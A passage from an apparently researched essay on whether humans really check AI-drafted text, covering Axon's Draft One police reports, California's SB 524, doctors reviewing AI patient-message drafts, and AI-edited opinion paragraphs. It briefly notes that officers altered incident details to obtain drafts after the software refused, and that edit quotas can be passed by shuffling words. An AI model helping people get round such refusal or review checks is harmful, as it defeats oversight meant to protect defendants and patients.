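Supporters reply that newspapers also ban plagiarism without catching every case. With a clear rule, honest contributors know what the editor expects, and the editor can reject a piece without first proving that it contains an error. This argument is fair for opinion pages, where readers want to know what a particular person thinks. It is weaker for a doctor with 20 messages to answer or someone writing in a second language, who may lose more from a ban than their readers gain.

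The reply also leaves the problem of false accusations unsolved. Under Wikipedia's rule, style alone is not enough evidence to punish an editor, since some people write like a language model. Someone who did write first can rarely prove it from the finished text and would need to have kept the earlier drafts.

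## The view that control must leave a record

Saved drafts can show who wrote first, and they also let someone else check the reviewer's work. Some people ask outsiders to rely on a responsible reviewer or on the designers of better tools. A third group would rather keep a record, so that a judge, a teacher or a colleague can compare what the model proposed with what the reviewer did about it.

Police reports show why a record might matter. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts a suspect who reached toward his waistband with one who reached into it. The second man may have been going for a gun, which could justify a search, a charge or a shooting. If a model drafted the report and the final version has "into", the defence will want to know where the word came from. The officer may have written it from memory, or the model may have guessed it from the audio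 and the officer missed it. The report reads the same in both cases, and a year later the officer may not remember. Without the model's first draft, nobody else can tell what the officer contributed or missed.

Experienced readers can't tell from the final text whether AI drafted it. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study in which 92 police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with AI. The supervisors rated the AI-drafted reports as less accurate on average, but they identified them no better than chance. A supervisor may therefore notice that a report is weak without knowing whether to retrain the officer or complain to the software company.

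### From body-camera audio to a police report

A police report is generally the only written record of an encounter, and officers rely on it when they testify months or years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, is a popular tool for drafting these reports.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a draft. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and the software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details to add, and the officer can type or dictate notes. A language model then turns the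 transcript and notes into a narrative.

The draft leaves out anything nobody said aloud unless the officer adds it. The model marks some gaps with bracketed placeholders, which the officer must resolve before submitting the report. After editing the draft, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, then submits the report or pastes it into the department's own records system.

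### The dispute over Draft One

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. At the time, the software did not save the model's draft, which disappeared once the officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window. EFF complained that nobody could then tell whether the officer or the model had written a given passage. If a report mentioned a "threatening gesture", the officer might have seen it or the model might have inferred it from the audio. The model might also report a suspect's "yeah" as agreement when the suspect only meant that they were listening.

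An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that the company discarded drafts by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports that Axon responded to the investigation by saying Draft One mirrored existing practice, in which departments save only the final report and officers are fully responsible for it. Another Axon manager pointed out that nobody makes an officer with a word processor save every draft.

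EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's drafts, whereas Draft One involves two parties, Axon and the officer. This seems right for the model's first draft, which the officer was supposed to check. The officer's own rewrites show only how that officer arrived at the wording. The manager's remark shows that Axon wanted to spare its customers from having to hand over drafts, but not that it expected the drafts to be bad.

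Some departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. But the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because its reports carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon's current guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers, which addresses part of EFF's complaint.

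### What California's law requires

California's SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every police agency in the state to adopt a policy on AI-drafted reports. Such a report must name each AI program used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer who prepared it must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The audit trail must identify the person who used AI and any footage used for the report.

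Summaries of the law differ on how much agencies must save. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's briefing, tells agencies to keep all drafts and record who made edits. The bill once required both, but the legislature removed these duties before passing it, as the versions published by CalMatters show.

| | An early version of the bill | The enacted law |
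|---|---|---|
| Drafts to keep | All drafts, and all changes to the AI's text | The AI's first draft |
| People the audit trail must name | Whoever used AI and whoever changed the report | Whoever used AI |
| Place of the disclosure | Every page | Every page or the body of the text |
| Officer's signed verification | Not required | Required |

Because of these cuts, comparing the first draft with the signed report shows everything that changed but not necessarily who changed it. If a sergeant asks for "toward" to be changed to "into", the law does not require any record of that request.

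The law also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This presumably stops a lawyer from treating the model's mistake as something the officer once said, though it doesn't stop anyone from using the draft to show what the officer failed to correct.

The law leaves out many uses of AI. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, another law firm's summary, explains that the law covers tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. If an officer types a few notes into a general chatbot and asks for a narrative, the law apparently would not require the officer to disclose that or save the draft.

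### Compliance and the courts

Departments seem to have found the law fairly easy to prepare for. A Fresno police spokesperson said in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that Draft One already produced the disclosure, the signed statement and the audit trail. The department still had to arrange storage for first drafts. San Diego's police do not allow AI to write reports, but their order *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (San Diego Police Department, 2025), issued the day before the law took effect, created the required policy anyway. By July 2026 the department was asking companies about report-writing tools, according to McWhinney's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (2026).

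Citing new legislation, Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for a feature that saves first drafts. The feature is off by default, so a California department that uses Draft One has to turn it on. Another setting deletes each saved draft along with the footage it came from. A department that keeps reports longer than footage would break the law by using that setting, and Axon advises such departments to leave it off.

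Axon saves the model's draft but not the notes the officer typed or dictated beforehand, although the log shows whether there were any. In the waistband example, if the officer's notes said "into his waistband" and the model repeated it, the phrase would look like the model's. In a separate appeal for the bill, EFF warned that an officer caught in a false statement could blame the AI and claim to have edited carelessly. The saved draft disproves that excuse if the statement isn't in it, but appears to support the excuse if the model took the statement from the officer's notes.

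There is little public evidence yet that lawyers or judges use the saved drafts. The best-known ruling on an AI-written report, by the federal judge Sara Ellis in Chicago, relied on other evidence. An immigration agent had given ChatGPT a sentence and several images and asked for a narrative about a use of force. Ellis wrote in a footnote, quoted in HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness*, that this "undermines the credibility" of such reports and "may explain the inaccuracy". Body-camera footage had exposed the discrepancies, according to Digital Watch's *AI use by US immigration agents sparks concern*. A first draft helps to show how such errors got into a report.

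Most cases will never get that far. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, in an article republished by FlaglerLive, notes that plea bargains settle more than 95% of US criminal cases, so a defendant may accept a deal based on a report that nobody has checked against anything. Prosecutors may be better placed to check, since they read reports before deciding on charges. Grigg reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (November 2026) that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives.

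### Students and authors

Teachers use records to see a student's judgement, which a correct final answer may not show. In the New York University exercise with the two group averages, $82.50 is the right figure whether the student calculated it or a model did. The student's decision log contains the rejected figure of $105 and the division that replaced it, so the teacher can check the reasoning and ask about it in class.

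However, a student who earns marks for a log has a reason to make it look good. They might invent a rejected suggestion or have a model write the log. Teachers can also ask for the saved conversation. They should avoid rewarding the number of rejections, because if all eight suggestions on a proposal are sound, the best log has eight acceptances.

Authors may need records to show that they own their work. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright covers what a human expresses, including creative changes to or arrangement of a model's output, but not the output itself. Prompts alone generally do not give the user enough control over the wording to qualify, and the office decides case by case whether a human contributed enough. It had already registered a novel that Elisa Shupe produced with ChatGPT, but only for the selection, coordination and arrangement of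 the text. A saved first draft would help an author in her position show which sentences were her own.

Proof of authorship is poor evidence that someone checked the text. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a reviewer who corrects 240 patients to 120 and deletes an invented claim about side effects has added almost nothing they could own, while a writer who restyles every sentence but leaves both errors in has a much stronger case for copyright.

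### When "kept" may mean unread

Records are least informative about the text that nobody changed. The final report in the table below says "into" in every row.

| What happened | Word in the first draft | What a comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The officer remembered the movement and corrected the draft | "toward" | A change, but not the reason for it |
| The officer watched the footage and agreed with the draft | "into" | No change |
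| The officer never read the sentence | "into" | No change |
| The officer put "into" in the notes and the model repeated it | "into" | No change |

Keeping a correct claim is the right decision, and most claims in a good draft will be correct. A claim labelled "kept" may therefore be one the reviewer checked carefully or one they neglected to check. A department that judged officers by how much they changed would penalize those who received accurate drafts.

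Draft One has an optional setting that lets a department require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words before they submit a report. Moving words around counts as a change. An officer with an accurate draft then has to alter sentences that were fine, and one who hasn't read the draft closely can pass by shuffling a few paragraphs. The record would contain plenty of edits in both cases.

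Time stamps can rule out some claims of careful reading. A 500-word draft takes about two minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute, so an officer who signs 30 seconds after it appears can't have read it all. A longer gap doesn't prove that the officer spent the time reading. Logs can also reveal evasion. Draft One blocks drafts for felonies and arrests by default, and its log shows when an officer changed the incident details to get a draft after being refused one.

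A stated check is more useful when someone else can repeat it. In Axon's standard statement, the officer confirms that the whole report matches their recollection. A note such as "hand movement checked at 02:14 on the video" commits the officer to a specific claim that a supervisor can look up in a few seconds. To write such a note, the officer would need access to the video. In Axon's system, people in a newly created role can't view footage unless an administrator grants permission, but they can still generate drafts from the transcripts if they have permission to use Draft One.

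A supervisor can test whether an officer is reading the drafts by having the software plant errors in them and counting how many the officer removes. Suppose the officer catches 15 of 20 planted errors over several months and also fixes 6 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, the officer is catching about 75% of both. The drafts then contained about 8 real errors (6 / 0.75), of which about 2 reached the final reports. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, so the officer may have missed as few as one real error or as many as six.

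The test's usefulness depends on how realistic the planted errors are. Departments can have Draft One insert errors, but Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Even an officer who only glances at the page will catch that, and a supervisor who used the result in the calculation above would conclude that the officer missed nothing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting the kinds of errors that models make and monitoring whether officers correct them. One such error appeared in tests at Carnegie Mellon University, where a model was told that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility and wrote that the victim had refused to go.

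A realistic planted error could end up in a criminal case if the officer missed it, so the software would have to record the miss and then remove the error before the officer signed. Draft One instead does not accept the report until the officer has removed every planted error. That prevents the harm, but the audit events Axon lists do not include how many errors the officer found without being prompted. The saved first draft doesn't contain the planted errors either, because the software adds them later.

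### Objections to keeping records

Police unions and some departments objected to the workload. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a lobbying group, told KVPR that the original bill would have put a significant burden on short-staffed forces, and it welcomed the narrower version. But saving a first draft automatically takes none of the officer's time. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) cites an estimate that the whole law might cost more than $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or some $250 each. The workload objection is much stronger against logs that require a reason for every claim, because filling them in could take as much time as the draft saved.

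Someone also has to read the records, since unread ones are probably worth little except in the few cases where a lawyer later asks for them. Each month, a department could compare a small random sample of reports with their first drafts and footage, which would still give officers a reason to read each draft. Police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried comparing AI-drafted reports with footage each month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

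The privacy objection has some force because a saved draft, though it mostly repeats the footage and the final report, may also contain a false accusation that the officer rightly deleted. Saving the draft preserves that accusation for years. SB 524 bars software companies from selling or sharing the information, but lets them access it to improve their systems. Axon deletes saved drafts when a court expunges a report held in its main records product, but according to its guide, another of its products can't delete them at all. Departments that keep drafts should limit who can open them and mark them clearly as unverified, which Axon's software does. Reviewers have privacy interests too, but saving two versions reveals much less about their working day than logging every keystroke.

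Axon's manager used "disclosure headaches" to mean legal exposure. A draft that an officer failed to correct can embarrass them in court, and a lawyer may raise the mistake every time the officer testifies. Supporters reply that this is part of the purpose, because a defendant should be able to find out that an officer signed a false report. A record can also protect a careful officer by showing that the model wrote "into" and the officer changed it to "toward". But exposure gives some people a reason to avoid the covered tools. They could use a private chatbot and leave no first draft, which would be worse than the arrangement EFF complained about.

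People may also write reasons for show. "Reviewed for accuracy" takes two seconds to type, and a model can produce a more convincing explanation for any edit. An experiment described later tests whether having to write a reason changes what people accept. Even if it does, the recorded reason may not be the real one, since a reviewer can accept a suggestion because it sounds good and justify it afterwards. Asking for reasons only where a charge or a diagnosis depends on the wording would at least give an inspector fewer explanations to check against the source.

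## Do reviewers find the errors, and how long does it take?

The three views of control differ first on whether reviewers find errors. Doctors who answer patients with AI drafts are a good test because they know the subject, can change every word and are answerable for what they send. If responsibility is enough for control, they should notice a dangerous mistake. If people instead approve whatever is easiest to approve, many doctors will miss it, and a saved draft will later show only that they kept the text.

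Researchers have studied these doctors in simulations and in live use. In a simulation, the researchers know exactly which drafts are wrong, but no real patient is waiting for the reply. In live use, with real patients, usually nobody counts the errors that doctors miss.

### Planted errors in patient messages

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics lists in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of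 diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem involving a sick child.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. An edit rate would count those doctors as having improved the text.

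The four errors call for different kinds of checking. A doctor can spot a wrong drug name by reading the draft, and outdated vaccine advice by knowing the current guidance. But the signs of the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were in the patient's message. To find those errors, a doctor had to work out what was wrong with the patient as if there were no draft, and that work appears already done when the reply is finished.

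Nineteen of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, although 19 had sent at least one reply that contained an error. In the same survey, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and a doctor who misses an error has no reason to think less of the draft. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors' satisfaction to judge whether the drafts are safe.

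Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the doctors less watchful. Medical Economics also mentions "functional fixedness", in which a plausible answer stops someone from considering other diagnoses. If the first explanation is right, doctors may miss an even larger share of errors at work, where serious ones are probably rarer than four in 18. But doctors at work often know the patient, and know that a mistake could hurt someone. The simulation can't show which effect is stronger.

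The study was also small, so if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 85%. Because every message came with a draft, nobody knows how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. The results are good evidence that a competent doctor's review is unreliable, but weaker evidence that the drafts caused doctors to miss errors.

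The experiment with mammograms described earlier comes closer to isolating the effect of a bad suggestion, because the same radiologists saw both right and wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, a larger drop than among the very experienced ones. Some of that drop may reflect help from the correct suggestions, and rating an image is a different task from checking a letter.

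### What doctors do with drafts at work

Doctors in live pilots appear far more critical. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven in working hospital record systems and 16 in simulations. Average use of the drafts was generally no higher than 20% in the live pilots that reported it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* adds that nearly all drafts needed editing before a clinician could send them.

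In one pilot that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and clinicians sent 2.6% with minimal or no edits. Use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses. If the first two figures are both shares of all drafts, about 15% of the drafts that physicians used (2.6 / 17.5) went out with minimal or no edits. That is well below the 35 to 45% in the simulation, but not negligible.

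A larger study in New York had a similar result. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they received over ten months. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined the model's instructions.

Some edits matter a great deal. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of a live pilot in San Diego, reproduces a draft to a patient who was losing weight on a prescription drug. The patient had mentioned that the pharmacy stocked a 1.75 mg dose, and the draft offered to prescribe it but recommended an appointment first. The doctor kept the friendly opening almost word for word but replaced the offer with a concern that the dose was fairly high and that the patient couldn't split it, and asked what the patient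 thought about the risk of side effects. The draft also promised to check whether the patient needed more lab tests. The doctor had already checked and wrote that none were needed before the next appointment.

The live and simulated results are compatible because doctors at work choose which drafts to use. In a real inbox, a doctor who dislikes a draft can start a blank reply, and that draft is then not counted among the edited ones. The doctors in Biro's simulation had to deal with every draft. Doctors also seem to choose sensibly. In a live study of 42 messages that Hu and colleagues include, clinicians' decisions to use a draft correlated strongly with automated measures of its quality.

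However, a doctor who picks the better-written drafts isn't necessarily picking the correct ones. San Diego's doctors complained that drafts were "overly nice" or too quick to recommend an appointment, and a doctor can reject a draft for either reason without finding an error in it. A warm, concise reply about a stomach bug might well be kept even if the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who rejects it has usually read it first, and may still have its diagnosis in mind while writing the new reply.

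Reviewers can also edit heavily and still miss errors. Suppose a hospital's model drafts 1,000 replies, 50 of which contain a serious error, and doctors start from 200 of the drafts. If they reject good and bad drafts at the same rate, they will use ten of the faulty ones. If they then miss two thirds of the errors, as in the simulation, about seven patients will get a wrong reply. The hospital's statistics could still show that doctors ignored 80% of the drafts and edited nearly all the rest.

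Nobody knows how accurate this is, because the live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed measured use, editing, time and opinions but not how many errors doctors missed. In one of the simulations, oncologists judged that about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. That study used messages from imaginary cancer patients, so the share is probably lower in an ordinary clinic's inbox, where many messages are about refills and paperwork.

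### Where review removes errors

There is also evidence that human review works. In another simulation in the same review, retina specialists answered 21 typical patient questions. Answers that GPT-4 drafted and a specialist edited scored higher for quality than those by specialists or models alone. However, the researchers hadn't planted any errors, and GPT-4's own answers were about as safe as the specialists', so the editors had fewer serious mistakes to find than Biro's doctors did.

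Doctors also correct facts in real medical notes. Guo and colleagues analysed 713 edits that 73 clinicians in California made to 200 AI-drafted notes. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, while only 4% changed how certain a statement was. One clinician changed a nonsensical dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. These clinicians were clearly reading what they signed, but the sample contained only edited notes, so it can't show how many notes clinicians signed unread or how many errors they overlooked.

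*For the record* cites apparently much stronger evidence from before large language models were used for medical notes. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), the share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Doctors in Massachusetts and Colorado dictated the 217 notes in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly.

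| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Review reduced the number of notes with a significant error by 121, and the transcriptionists' stage accounted for 106 of those. The doctors then roughly halved the remaining errors, from 41 to 21. The doctors' result is more relevant to AI drafts today, because a doctor who receives one usually has no transcriptionist to check it first.

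Even the half that doctors caught may be too high an estimate for AI drafts. They were checking words they had spoken themselves, and speech software's mistakes are often obvious, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". A language model's errors are usually harder to spot. The transcriptionists also had a recording to check against, and checking was their whole job, whereas a doctor checks drafts between patients.

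Some doctors apparently signed notes after barely reading them, or without reading them at all. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a blank, such as a row of question marks, for the doctor to fill in. These blanks are hard to miss, yet 16 of the signed notes still had them. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The researchers wondered whether doctors had the time and resources to review their notes even superficially.

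One of the errors that both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed was an omission. The doctor had dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed, and the software dropped "as needed". The sentence still read well, but it now meant that the drug should be given around the clock.

People whose only task is to find errors miss some too. When two of the researchers' annotators independently marked up the same 33 notes, each overlooked about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one caught were minor changes to everyday words, but a fifth involved clinical information. A second reader seems worthwhile where a mistake could do serious harm.

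These results give some support to relying on a responsible reviewer, if the reviewer has a source to check against, enough time, and checking as their main task. A busy doctor reviewing a draft reply often has only the source.

### Knowing that a model wrote the text

*Accepted with Minor Revisions*, the experiment on scientific abstracts, came close to testing whether people read a text more critically when they know that a model wrote it. The researchers told about half of the 297 participants, most of them students with a background in computer science, whether a person or GPT-4o had written the abstracts they were revising. The table shows the average number of character edits per abstract.

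| Who wrote the abstract | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 310 | 248 |
| AI | 245 | 211 |

Participants who didn't know the source edited the AI's abstracts less than the human ones, apparently because they found them easier to read. On average, they rated the AI's abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability and the human abstracts 68. When participants knew the source, the difference in editing was smaller and could have been due to chance.

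The gap narrowed because people edited the human abstracts less once they knew a person had written them. The researchers suggest a social reason, such as reluctance to rewrite another researcher's work. If anything, disclosure also led people to edit the AI's abstracts slightly less, and the drop was marked among participants who said they would use AI for such writing themselves.

The edits may have been better even though there were fewer of them. Reviewers accepted 77% of the AI abstracts when the editor knew the source and 71% when the editor did not, although this difference too could be due to chance. They accepted about 73% of the human abstracts in both cases.

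The experiment measured how much reviewers edited and whether they approved of the result, but it contained no planted errors, so it can't show whether people find more mistakes when they know a model wrote the text. Biro's doctors knew a model had written their drafts and still missed most of the mistakes. Low edit rates and missed faults also occur outside medicine and computer science. In experiments described in the next two sections, people edited only 23% of AI-drafted opinion paragraphs, and students accepted some deliberately flawed suggestions.

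### Time in live pilots

Hospitals adopt AI drafts largely to save time, but the live pilots have found little or no saving. In San Diego, researchers used the record system's logs to time 10,679 replies by 122 doctors. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who never received any. They measured reading time from when a doctor opened a message to when the doctor started a reply, and reply time from then until the doctor sent it.

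When doctors had drafts, their reading time rose by 21.8% and their replies were 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 16.6% to a rise of 6.2%, so the drafts may not have sped up the writing. The longer replies may be good for patients, but the drafts don't seem to have saved doctors time overall.

In the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a doctor can read about 124 words in 31 seconds. The pilot's draft about knee and elbow pain was 103 words long, and the doctor also had to read the patient's message. Doctors could keep checking after they started the reply, and the figures include messages where they ignored the draft. Even so, doctors began half the replies within about half a minute, which leaves little time to compare a draft with the patient's chart.

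At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading, writing or reply time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the New York researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per response. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing drafts might offset this saving.

One reason is that the New York software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the total at more than 55,000 messages. For every 100 messages, staff wrote about 20 replies. Even if they saved 20 seconds on each reply, they would lose all 400 seconds if they spent five seconds glancing at each of the 80 unneeded drafts. A hospital could avoid much of this waste by having the software draft a reply only when a clinician asks for one.

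Clinicians often feel less burdened even when the drafts don't measurably save them time. At Stanford, their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. In another live pilot, 72% of clinicians believed the tool could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought it could cut their time in the inbox. This relief is a benefit, since starting from a blank page is tiring, but clinicians may also feel less burdened because they are thinking less about each reply. In Biro's simulation, where the doctors missed two thirds of the errors, 80% of them said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload.

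### The Dartmouth estimate

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, but they didn't time anyone, and no doctor edited a draft for a real patient.

The 146,000 conversations in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) are past messages from 2020 to 2024, each with the reply that a clinician sent. The researchers used about 144,000 of them to train models and drew their test messages from the other 2,000. They then had models draft replies and compared these with what clinicians had written. The messages were real, or closely based on real ones, but the drafting was simulated because the hospital network did not allow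 the use of these models for live messages.

A second model estimated how much editing each draft would need by checking the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. The clinician would have to add anything missing from the draft and delete anything left over. Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has five, and two match. The draft then covers 50% of the reply (its recall), and 40% of the draft is usable (its precision). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.44, which Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret as a 44% reduction in editing.

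The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, so by this measure a doctor would still have to do about three quarters of the work. These models came about as close to a given doctor's reply as a colleague did, since one clinician's reply scored 0.24 when the researchers treated it as a draft for another.

Much of the predicted editing may therefore reflect differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the model. For example, some clinicians thought patients should be told what to do if they got worse, while others considered such plans a burden on the patient. The score probably also overstates how much doctors would edit, because a doctor may keep an adequate sentence even if they would have written a different one. That would save time, but it might also lead doctors to send something they would never have written.

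Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies to patients, but only 2% of replies from models without special guidance included such questions. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who starts from that draft has to notice the missing question without any cue in the text. When the researchers trained their models using the kinds of content that clinicians include, the share of replies with questions about symptoms rose to 29%, so better models could remove part of this problem.

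The estimates of time come from Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study. Dartmouth quotes him as saying that editing 75% of a message may take a doctor more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when doctors edit less than 30%. He also says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and that the improved models could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. These are informed guesses, and the team plans to measure editing time in later work. For now, the San Diego logs are better evidence about time, even though they cover far fewer messages.

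### Time spent on clinical notes

The evidence that AI drafting saves time is stronger for consultation notes, which software drafts from a recording of the conversation. In the live studies that *For the record* reviews, doctors generally spent less time writing notes after they got the software, but most of these studies compared the same doctors before and after, without a control group. A trial of two commercial products found modest changes, and only one product did better than usual care. Studies whose researchers declared financial ties to the product also reported time savings more consistently than other studies.

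Few studies measure how long doctors spend editing the drafts. In simulations, they averaged 4.5 minutes per note, which would add up to 90 minutes a day for a doctor who saw 20 patients. Doctors at work may be faster because they know their patients and have just had the conversation, or because they check less. Researchers can't tell which from the logs used in most live studies, since less time in the note looks like an improvement either way.

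The notes need checking. The same review cites estimates that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes are invented and that 44% of those could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. For notes of 40 sentences, that would mean about three invented sentences in every five notes and one potentially serious invention in every four notes. The estimated rate of omissions, which are harder to spot, is 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript.

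### Savings that come from checking less

A doctor can save time with a draft by typing less or by thinking less about the reply. Suppose a reply takes 100 seconds to write from scratch. One doctor spends 60 seconds comparing the draft with the patient's message and chart, then 30 editing it, and saves 10 seconds. Another glances at the draft for 10 seconds, edits it for 20 and saves 70. In the log, the second doctor looks far more efficient, but 50 of the 60 extra seconds saved come from checking less.

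If managers then expect everyone to answer messages at the second doctor's pace, the first doctor has to check less too. Each of them can still change any draft and is still responsible for the result. But the hospital has in effect used the time needed for oversight for something else, and the savings it reports depend on doctors checking drafts less than its safety policy assumes.

Seegmiller and colleagues describe the same dilemma. If doctors have to edit drafts heavily, the drafts don't save time, and if doctors send poor drafts unedited, patients may be harmed. A better model reduces the editing, but it shortens a proper check much less, because the doctor can't know whether a draft is correct without comparing it with the message and the chart. As drafts improve, checking becomes most of the remaining work, so a doctor under pressure has few ways to save time other than checking less.

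Some drafts save time even when doctors check them properly. A doctor can confirm the date of an appointment or the instructions for a form in a few seconds, and the draft spares them the typing. Hu and colleagues report that the drafts were less reliable for clinically complex questions. A hospital could therefore offer drafts for routine messages and leave doctors to write their own replies about new symptoms. But the software would have to sort the messages correctly, and a parent's message about a child's upset stomach may seem routine.

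## Does an edited draft still say what its author thinks?

A reviewer can check a reply about an upset stomach against the patient's message and chart, but an opinion has no source outside the author's head. If an author mildly supports a policy and the model's draft calls it essential, the draft misstates the author's view even if it contains no factual errors. In principle, the author is the best person to catch this kind of mistake, since nobody else knows their view as well.

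### What writers approved and what readers saw

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with 1,501 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Each writer received three political propositions drawn at random from 100, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The researchers told the writer to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writer then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

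Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small. The edits had a median Levenshtein ratio of 0.96, which in a 125-word paragraph means changing roughly 30 to 60 characters, or five to ten words, depending on the formula. The writers had set out their own views minutes earlier, so a mismatch should have been easy to spot. The result weakens the argument that people who write first are well prepared to judge a model's wording, at least when the model gives them a complete alternative.

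A separate group of 10,017 readers, who were not told that AI might be involved, then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes. About ten people rated each paragraph. The main comparison used the AI paragraphs as edited by the writers and left out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, so it covers text that people might plausibly have sent.

| Readers' impression of the text or its writer | Average change with AI (points out of 100) |
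|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

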